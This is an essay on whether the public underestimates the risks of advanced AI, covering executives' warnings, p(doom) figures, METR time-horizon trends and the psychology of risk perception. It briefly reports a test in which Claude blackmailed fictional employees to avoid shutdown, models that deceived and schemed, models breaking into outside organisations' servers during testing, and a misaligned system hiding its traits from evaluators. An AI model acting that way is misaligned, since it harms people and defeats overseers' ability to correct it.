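# Warnings that the public underestimates the risks of advanced AI, and the critique of grandiosity in talk about AI

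## What AI company leaders say about the risks, and what their critics say about them

Several leaders of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everybody, and that most people do not appreciate how serious the danger is. Critics answer that such warnings advertise the product, or that the people who issue them have come to see themselves as prophets. Long before these companies existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The current argument is unusual because many of the people issuing the warnings also build and sell the technology.

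Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that most people underestimate both "just how radical the upside of AI could be" and "how bad the risks could be". The essay is mostly about the upside. Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic had until then said little about the benefits partly to "avoid grandiosity". He disliked hearing company leaders and AI risk campaigners talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. Critics now make a similar complaint about people who warn of AI's risks.

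### Powerful AI and the five classes of risk

Amodei dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system, probably similar to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or giving people instructions. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking questions when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, alone or in teams. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

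The word "country" matters because millions of brilliant people working together to do harm would be more like a hostile state than a lone criminal for the police to deal with. Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would be all-powerful or transform the world within days, because experiments take time, data runs out, and laws and habits slow progress.

In 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers, he again said it could be one to two years away, and he saw "a very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few years. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and listed five things a national security adviser should then worry about.

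1. Autonomy risks. The AI may pursue ends that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Companies grow models through training more than they design them, and training sometimes produces strange, persistent behaviour. If a destructive trait appears in a system that outthinks its overseers and behaves well during tests, people may discover the trait only when they can no longer stop the system.
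2. Misuse for destruction. At present the people with the skill to release a plague rarely want to, and the people who want to rarely have the skill. A model that coaches an amateur through every step would break that link, and a single success could kill millions.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator needs soldiers and policemen, who sometimes refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that check, and a government that had them could make its rule permanent, perhaps over the whole world. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but his list also includes democracies and AI companies.
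4. Economic disruption. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If the economy stops needing most people's work, ordinary citizens lose the leverage that keeps democracy honest, and a few very rich owners gain it.
5. Indirect effects. This is a catch-all for what might go wrong when a century of scientific progress arrives in a decade: botched changes to human biology, for example, or people who let an AI direct every move they make.

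Only some of these risks could end in extinction. A world in which nobody has bargaining power or a sense of purpose would be terrible even if everyone survived. Amodei's use of "catastrophe" therefore covers much more than human extinction, which causes problems when people later assign it a probability.

The evidence for the five risks is uneven. For autonomy, Amodei can point to experiments. In one test, Claude was told that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same. For biology, he cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were already giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He also concedes what he considers the best objection, that disturbed loners may lack the patience for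 a project that takes months. His argument about seizing power rests mostly on what the technology would make possible.

Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He denies that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable or even probable, and says humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. He uses "doomerism" for the view that disaster is a foregone conclusion.

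### Who else has warned

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told US senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing us was "above zero", and said in 2025 that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long term. The quotations appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of that nonprofit's review of AI companies. The warnings are Musk's own, and the reviewers add that xAI as a company does not publicly share information about extreme risks.

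Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been less consistent. Shin (2023) quotes an old remark of his, made at least partly as a joke, that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). The *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* shows that he was more worried about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". By 2025 his emphasis had changed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). He told Congress that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and his blog posts focused on the benefits of superintelligence, meaning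 AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In September 2026 he joined Amodei in calling for slower development.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. No leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers kept the statement short to make this easier. The sentence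 gives no probability, date or remedy, which probably helped more than 350 people agree on it.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he was optimistic because he thought humanity would be more likely to rally against the risk as it rose.

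### Who rejects the warnings

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the most prominent opponent of these warnings within the industry. He told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate. He thinks companies should address them with engineering under existing law, and he suspects that the leaders who ask for new rules really want relief from the old ones. On Ezra Klein's podcast that week, he called the forecasts unscientific and harmful, since they might frighten young people out of going to college. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that he said of the forecasters, "Their track record is horrible".

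Huang's position has some weaknesses. His 0% estimate only covers the years to 2030, so someone could accept it and still expect disaster in 2040. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that only weeks earlier Huang had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. And if Altman's and Amodei's motives are open to question, so are Huang's, because Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on and would probably lose money in a slowdown.

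In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Amodei says that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who for years led AI research at Meta, thinks AI models will not do anything dangerous unprompted. On this view, a model trained to follow instructions is like a robot vacuum cleaner, which does not murder its owner because nothing would give it the impulse to. This is an opponent's one-line summary and may well oversimplify what LeCun believes. Amodei answers that models have already deceived, cheated and schemed in ways their makers did not want.

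### Hype and grandiosity are different complaints

Critics who target the speakers rather than their claims tend to mix two complaints. The first is that the warnings are hype, which goes beyond the evidence about AI's power and helps the people who sell it, because a machine that could end the world sounds impressive and perhaps worth investing in. The second is that the speakers are grandiose, presenting AI, or their own part in building it, as a mission that will save or end the world, often in religious terms.

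Huang's talk of "ulterior reasons" is a form of the complaint about hype. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made an earlier version of that complaint within hours of the 2023 statement. She wrote that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their actual practices, which she said included data theft, energy use and biased systems. In her view, the warnings benefit the industry by drawing attention away from existing harms, whether or not they help sell anything. Goudarzi (2023), who quoted Bender in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why the builders keep releasing and improving the technology if they have such grave fears about it.

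In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gave the fear of sounding like a propagandist as a reason for talking less about AI's benefits. It turned out that people could also hear talk of its dangers as propaganda.

The grandiosity complaint is about the role that speakers claim for themselves. In 2025 Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI, and it pointed to his support for a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic and everyone else (Fortune, 2025). Sales figures could not settle this dispute, because it is about whether Amodei thinks he is indispensable.

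Grandiosity and self-interest can occur separately. An engineer who believes that the fate of the species rests on her team may be sincere and have nothing to sell, and still be grandiose. A company lawyer's dry, careful paper in favour of a safety licence that only three firms could afford would be self-serving but not grandiose.

The two complaints also call for different evidence. Someone who suspects hype would need to compare the warnings with what AI systems can do and look at who profits, while someone who suspects grandiosity would need to read the speeches and essays and find out how audiences react to them. Neither kind of evidence is enough to establish whether the danger is real. People can profit from warning about a real danger, as sellers of smoke alarms do.

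### Five things a person can underestimate

The claim that most people underestimate the risks is also ambiguous. People might underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, or they might get the probability right and underestimate the severity. For example, two people might both see a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but one is imagining an accident that kills ten thousand people and the other the death of all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 100 lives in the first case and 80 million in the second, 800,000 times as many.

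People also disagree about timing. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2060 may agree with Amodei about everything else and still see no reason for a legislature to act this year.

People can also be out of date about what AI can already do, and this is the easiest mistake to check. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the startup Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. Even so, anyone who still thinks of AI as a chatbot that gets arithmetic wrong underestimates what it can do, whether or not the warnings about extinction are right.

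The remaining sense of "underestimate" concerns priority, and the 2023 statement uses this sense when it addresses how much attention and money the danger deserves compared with other dangers. A person can hold accurate beliefs about AI's probability of causing harm, the severity and timing of that harm, and AI's capability, and still rank AI below malaria, because the ranking also depends on values and on whether anyone can do something useful about the problem. Calling that ranking an underestimate is more contentious than applying the word to a mistaken belief about timing.

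Amodei uses more than one of these senses. His 2024 sentence, read literally, is about severity ("how bad the risks could be"). His 2026 complaint is mainly about priority, and he aims it at American policymakers. In a footnote, he writes that the public does seem very concerned about AI, although he thinks some of that concern, such as the worry about water use, is misplaced. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written from an advance copy of the same essay, reported that he feared government, tech companies and the public were all "vastly underestimating what could go wrong". The two accounts are compatible if the public worries a great deal but mostly about the wrong things. Polls showing widespread anxiety about AI would therefore not refute Amodei, and evidence of public indifference would support him on only some of the five.

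### What p(doom) measures

People in the field use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Journalists collect these figures and list them side by side, which makes them look like competing measurements of the same quantity.

People who estimate the risk from AI usually don't specify both the outcome and the period. At an event in September 2025, Axios asked Amodei for his estimate, using a term it defined for readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term and gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. Judging by his own five classes of risk, that covers much more than the destruction of humanity. He gave the other 75 percent to things going "really, really well", which leaves no chance of a mediocre future. He sounds more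 like he was conveying a mood than giving a worked estimate. A safety researcher who was leaving Anthropic was far more specific, giving both the outcome and a period of ten years, as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
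| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI destroys the world | none reported | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | societal collapse | none reported | Scribner |
| Departing Anthropic researcher | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Tom's Hardware |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | end of the world | by 2030 | Hong |

Amodei gives the highest figure in the table, but the departing researcher may well be more frightened than he is. Hinton could stand by his estimate of 10 to 20 percent and still think extinction very unlikely, because societies can collapse and leave survivors.

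The period an estimate covers matters just as much, because two people who both say "10 percent" may disagree tenfold about the risk next year. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years comes to about 1 percent a year, while a 10 percent chance over a century comes to about 0.1 percent a year. At the higher yearly rate, the risk over a century would be about 65 percent.

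Some p(doom) figures also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expressed fear about the case in which people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who thinks that case is unlikely could share his fear and still report a low p(doom). Pichai's answer raises a similar problem because it depends on whether the number should include humanity's efforts to save itself.

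Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. A month later, Huang complained that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton had already conceded this, and the objection also applies to Huang's own estimate of zero.

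## Why people might underestimate an unprecedented danger, and why they might overestimate it

If most people underestimate the risks of AI, as Amodei claims, something must push their errors in the same direction. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives one reason: people who looked only at what AI could do at the time took it for something mundane, like a new app or cryptocurrency, and missed where the trend was heading. Psychologists have documented other errors that could have the same effect. Put together, they make this argument:

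1. AI improves by roughly constant multiples, but people extrapolate in straight lines, so they expect powerful AI too late.
2. People judge AI by the models they have used, while the companies have already seen later ones.
3. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember an AI catastrophe.
4. A loss a thousand times larger does not feel a thousand times worse, so people give the largest losses too little weight.
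5. The claim sounds like science fiction, so many people dismiss it before they have weighed it.
6. Therefore, most people underestimate the risk.

Straight-line guesses and outdated impressions are mistakes about how capable AI is or will soon be. They are also mistakes about danger only if more capable AI is more dangerous. Amodei thinks it is, but someone could expect powerful AI next year and still expect it to be safe.

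### Straight lines and doublings

Psychologists call the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it were linear "exponential growth bias". In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. In tasks like this, it was common for two-thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the right value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

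Wagenaar and Timmers give a formula for the error in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, people extrapolate it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. With β at 0.2, a person who has watched something double at every step expects it to grow by only about 15 percent at each later step. People did better with the decreasing series that Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) presented in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, where about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers extrapolated them correctly.

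Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately but often guessed too low on exponential ones. People also seem not to notice this error. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) gave participants a financial incentive on similar tasks, and the participants still strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

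The bias also appears with something as familiar as a loan. Stango and Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), used an American survey that asked people what they would repay in total on a hypothetical one-year instalment loan, and what interest rate those payments implied. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. The households that made the largest errors tended to borrow more and save less.

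All these researchers gave people numbers to work with. Most people never see a series of numbers about AI, although one is available, so they may be making no extrapolation at all rather than a bad one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon will probably succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not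 mean that the model works alone for two hours.

METR's latest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models' time horizon had reached about one work week by November 2026 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Suppose that the work week is 40 hours and the doubling continues. The horizon would double 6.67 times in two years, at 3.6 months per doubling, and so grow by a factor of about 100. By late 2028, AI could do tasks that take a person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. At the same doubling time, the horizon was about 4 hours a year ago, so it has grown by 36 hours since then. Someone who expected it to keep growing by 36 hours a year would predict 112 hours, or just under three weeks, which is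 about 1/36 of the exponential estimate. Wagenaar's formula, with β at 0.2, gives about two and a half weeks, which is close to the straight-line estimate.

That is a large error, but someone who knows that growth is exponential still has to estimate how fast it is. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. All the rows below start from one work week in November 2026.

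| Method | Horizon in November 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line | 3 weeks |
| Doubling every 196 days | 13 weeks |
| Doubling every 131 days | 48 weeks |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 102 weeks |
| Doubling every 89 days | 295 weeks |

The fastest exponential's answer is about 22 times as long as the slowest's, which is less than five times as long as the straight line's. So someone who has overcome the bias can still be badly wrong. For example, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 she extrapolated the exponential and guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, by then working at METR, she thought the guess was much too low.

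Most or all real examples of exponential growth also face some limit, so an S-shaped curve may describe the long run better, as *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) notes. People who extrapolate in straight lines may therefore be less wrong about the distant future than the laboratory results suggest. An early 2026 commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The doubling time from November is somewhat longer than 89 days, but METR had changed its tasks by then, which could easily explain the difference. METR says that it has seen no slowdown, and that it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-shaped curve where the curve will flatten.

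### Whether task length measures the right thing

The time horizon might grow exponentially without AI becoming more useful, or more dangerous, at the same rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably made some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 easier to achieve. Outside that range, Fithian found that difficulty rises by a fairly steady amount each time task length doubles, so the problem affects current models less.

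METR also often has to estimate how long tasks would take people. In the January version, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a horizon of "one work week" could be two days or more than two weeks.

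A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR has found a similar gap. When it asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, its staff judged none of the results good enough, although the best model had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" within a year.

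How much this matters depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer is a well-defined task, because the attacker can tell at once whether it worked, whereas taking over a country presumably requires a lot of judgment.

The doubling time, if even roughly right, gives an estimate of how outdated impressions of AI can be. Someone whose opinion dates from a year ago is judging by a model with about a tenth of the current horizon. A company that finishes a model 3.6 months before releasing it has seen one with twice the horizon of those available to the public. By this measure, the companies do have an advantage, but anyone who tries a current model can see most of what a year-old opinion misses.

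### Missing memories and very large numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, collected the relevant psychology in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). One bias is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. In an experiment he describes, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Accidents come to mind more easily because newspapers report them more. He also describes people on flood plains who prepared only for floods no worse than the last one they remembered. In the same way, someone might treat the AI break-ins of July 2026 as the worst that AI can do.

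Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they feel. If AI carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would still be about 90 percent, so ten such years should barely change the mind of someone deciding whether the annual risk is 1 percent or zero. They would be much stronger evidence against an annual risk of 30 percent, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years would then be less than 3 percent.

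Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, built a theory of politics on this problem in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to make rules. Wiener thinks societies mismanage rare catastrophes because people have no examples in mind, they become numb to mass death, and the law fails to deter anyone, since there may be no court left to sue in after a global catastrophe. He concludes that societies should act in advance against risks that are too dangerous to learn about from experience. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern. Surveys can test whether this is true of AI. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, which campaigners on any one risk might overlook.

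The numbing has experimental support. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. The respondents probably pictured one bird covered in oil and based their answer on that image, regardless of the number.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied judgments about human extinction directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with more than 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone thought extinction was the worst of the three. But in the basic version, only about 23 percent thought the difference between 80 percent dying and everybody dying was greater than the difference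 between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying. A philosopher who cares about all future generations would usually share this minority view, because extinction prevents those generations from existing. The share was considerably higher when the question was about zebras, and it rose to about 77 percent when the researchers said that the survivors would go on to build a far better world.

These answers suggest that most people think about the immediate deaths and forget the future until somebody mentions it. It is less clear that this is a mistake, because someone who cares mainly about people now alive can understand the numbers and still think the loss of the first 80 percent matters most. The bird study is better evidence of an error, since few people would defend the view that 198,000 extra birds are worth eight dollars.

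Less evidence supports the idea that people dismiss AI risk because it resembles science fiction. Amodei thinks that when concern peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention with language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and that this made a backlash inevitable. But this is his impression of one political episode, with no comparison group. Fiction could also make people overestimate the risk. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) found that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning an election became more likely to predict that he would. Audiences have imagined rebellious machines for decades, so if availability makes people neglect dangers they cannot picture, it should also make them exaggerate this one.

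### What 10 percent in ten years would mean

People may also underestimate a risk because they do not compare it with anything. The researcher who left Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10 percent. If the chance is exactly 10 percent and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, which makes the annual risk about 1.05 percent.

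Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that a member of the public should not normally face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from an industrial hazard. A 1.05 percent risk is about 105 times that limit and about 90 times an average American's yearly chance of dying on the roads. Roughly 40,000 of about 340 million Americans die that way each year, and governments license drivers, inspect cars and set speed limits to control the risk.

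The comparison still works if the researcher's figure is much too high. The ten-year risk would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for the annual risk to meet the British limit. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI over the decade implies a personal risk several times that of dying on the roads, though someone who gives that estimate may feel that they have dismissed the subject.

But officials count road deaths, while the 10 percent is one worried person's opinion, since no comparable data exist for human extinction. The arithmetic shows what someone who sincerely holds that opinion should prioritize, but it gives no reason to hold it. It also applies only to a catastrophe that kills everyone, so it can't use Amodei's 25 percent, which includes much milder disasters.

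### Dread, worst cases and cascades

Psychologists who study risk have at least as much evidence that people overestimate dangers like this one. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reported how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The League members ranked X-rays twenty-second, while experts ranked them seventh.

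Slovic found that two groups of qualities explained much of how ordinary people saw a hazard. People fear dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and capable of killing many at once, a group of qualities he called dread. They also worry about dangers that are new, invisible and poorly understood. Experts' rankings of hazards followed expected deaths much more closely. Advanced AI has nearly all the qualities in both groups, so Slovic's results would predict exaggerated fear of AI, whereas Wiener predicts neglect.

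The two can be partly reconciled. People may dread AI a great deal when someone brings it up but not think about it otherwise. Slovic's comparison can also show that people exaggerate a risk only where there is a reasonable count of deaths to check against, as with X-rays. And he thought dread reflected more than ignorance, because a yearly average of deaths leaves out things people care about, such as whether they chose the risk and whether it could kill a whole town at once.

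Cass Sunstein described another way to overreact in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome frightens people enough, he argued, they attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance, which is sensible. But they would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount they would pay by less than half.

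A frightened audience might respond to a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI in much the same way as to a 0.1 percent risk. That would be a serious problem, because AI would be far more dangerous than the roads at 10 percent but comparable to them at 0.1 percent.

Vivid stories can make people overestimate a danger. Yudkowsky's chapter, which people usually cite for biases that hide danger, also covers the conjunction fallacy, in which adding details to a story makes it seem more probable, although each detail can only make it less so. If a story about an AI takeover has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 33 percent chance. Amodei reasonably replies that his concern does not depend on any one story. Five independent routes to disaster with a 5 percent chance each would give a total risk of about 23 percent. Much of the disagreement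 about AI risk is over whether the steps or the routes matter more, and knowing about the fallacy does not resolve it.

Fear also spreads between people. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Sunstein, describes how a claim can become more believable simply because more people repeat it. Some people repeat it because they assume others know something, and some keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous. Activists and officials who understand the process can start it deliberately. One of the paper's cases is the 1989 alarm over Alar, a chemical used on apples. Demand for apples fell sharply after a television programme linked Alar to cancer in children, although the scientific evidence was much weaker than the reaction suggested.

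A famous executive who predicts disaster on television is well placed to start such a cascade. But a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and the same social pressure can also keep people silent. The Center for AI Safety gave this silence as its reason for keeping its 2023 statement so short. If the Center was right, people who were privately worried may have heard nothing from others and concluded that nobody else was worried.

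### Whether insiders know better

Amodei's argument draws on his experience at Anthropic as well as on psychology. He writes that from inside the company he can "feel the pace of progress", partly because of the models due in the next few months. Outsiders cannot see those models, so perhaps they should defer to people who can.

METR, an outside organisation, examined some of this evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems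 do the work of building more capable ones.

So Anthropic's employees probably know something important that the public cannot see. Yet METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Even METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen the evidence, remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

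Insiders at other companies might form a different impression. The short task horizons that Naam reports also come from internal data, at OpenAI and Google. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing similar figures, though he discusses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. Until Anthropic publishes them, the advice to "trust the insiders" is hard to follow because it is unclear which ones to trust. Jensen Huang, who sells chips to all these companies and presumably knows a good deal about their plans, is not worried about the end of the world.

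People inside a company also learn from each other, read the same papers and usually own shares whose value depends on AI becoming very powerful. Agreement among a hundred employees is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better with more computing power and training. Trusting this trend has worked well for them for a decade, but people who have built careers on it will probably be among the last to notice if it ends.

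Selection adds to the problem, especially among AI safety researchers. If a thousand equally well-informed engineers made honest but widely varying guesses about the risk, and the fifty with the highest guesses took jobs in AI safety, a survey of safety researchers would produce an alarming average even if the other 950 engineers were calm. Staff at AI companies who don't work on safety may be selected in the opposite direction, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to help build it. Selection doesn't show that the worried researchers are wrong. Epidemiologists know more about epidemics than anyone else, even though people who fear epidemics are probably more likely to enter the field.

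Working at a frontier AI company helps someone judge what the next model will do, and perhaps how often models misbehave in testing. It helps much less with judging whether a terrorist could keep a virus alive in a garage, or whether governments would cooperate in an emergency. Inside experience does not always support alarm. Amodei, criticising people who think catastrophe is inevitable, says that those who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong.

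### From the direction of an error to its size

Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the formula that produced their numbers, so they could tell that their participants guessed too low. Slovic could compare fears of X-rays with estimates of deaths from X-rays. Nobody knows the right answer for catastrophe from AI, so nobody can check people's guesses this way. The psychology can still suggest where to look for mistakes. Someone who has not tried a recent model probably underestimates what AI can do, and someone who has just watched a frightening film should probably distrust their sense of the odds.

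But measurements of these tendencies, such as a β of 0.2 on a pollution index and a $3 difference in the price of an electric shock, cannot be combined into a correction that turns a guess of 2 percent into the true figure. Discovering that a person is biased also doesn't show that the opposite view is correct. If Amodei trusts trends too much and Huang has a business to protect, their estimates of 25 percent and zero both become less informative, but the risk itself doesn't change. Finding out how large it is requires evidence about AI itself, such as how models behave when they detect no monitoring, whether safeguards work, and how much help an amateur could get in making a weapon.

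## The argument against grandiose talk about AI

Amodei thinks the danger from AI is real, but he also objects to grandiose talk about AI. He first raised this objection to explain why he had said so little about AI's benefits, and in 2026 he extended it to people who warn about the dangers. Critics outside the industry make a similar objection, and several of them direct it at him.

### Why Amodei said little about the benefits

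In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives four reasons for having concentrated on the risks. The first, which he calls leverage, is that time spent on the risks achieves more, because market forces will probably deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he says, whereas people's choices can greatly change how likely the risks are. The argument is reasonable, but the same essay weakens it by listing nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that achieved less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. AI could be held back in the same way, so market forces may not deliver its benefits.

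Amodei also worried about looking like a propagandist. A company that describes the wonders of its product may seem to be distracting people from the product's faults. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what you already own.

He has two worries about grandiosity. He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". Someone could easily share one of these worries without the other.

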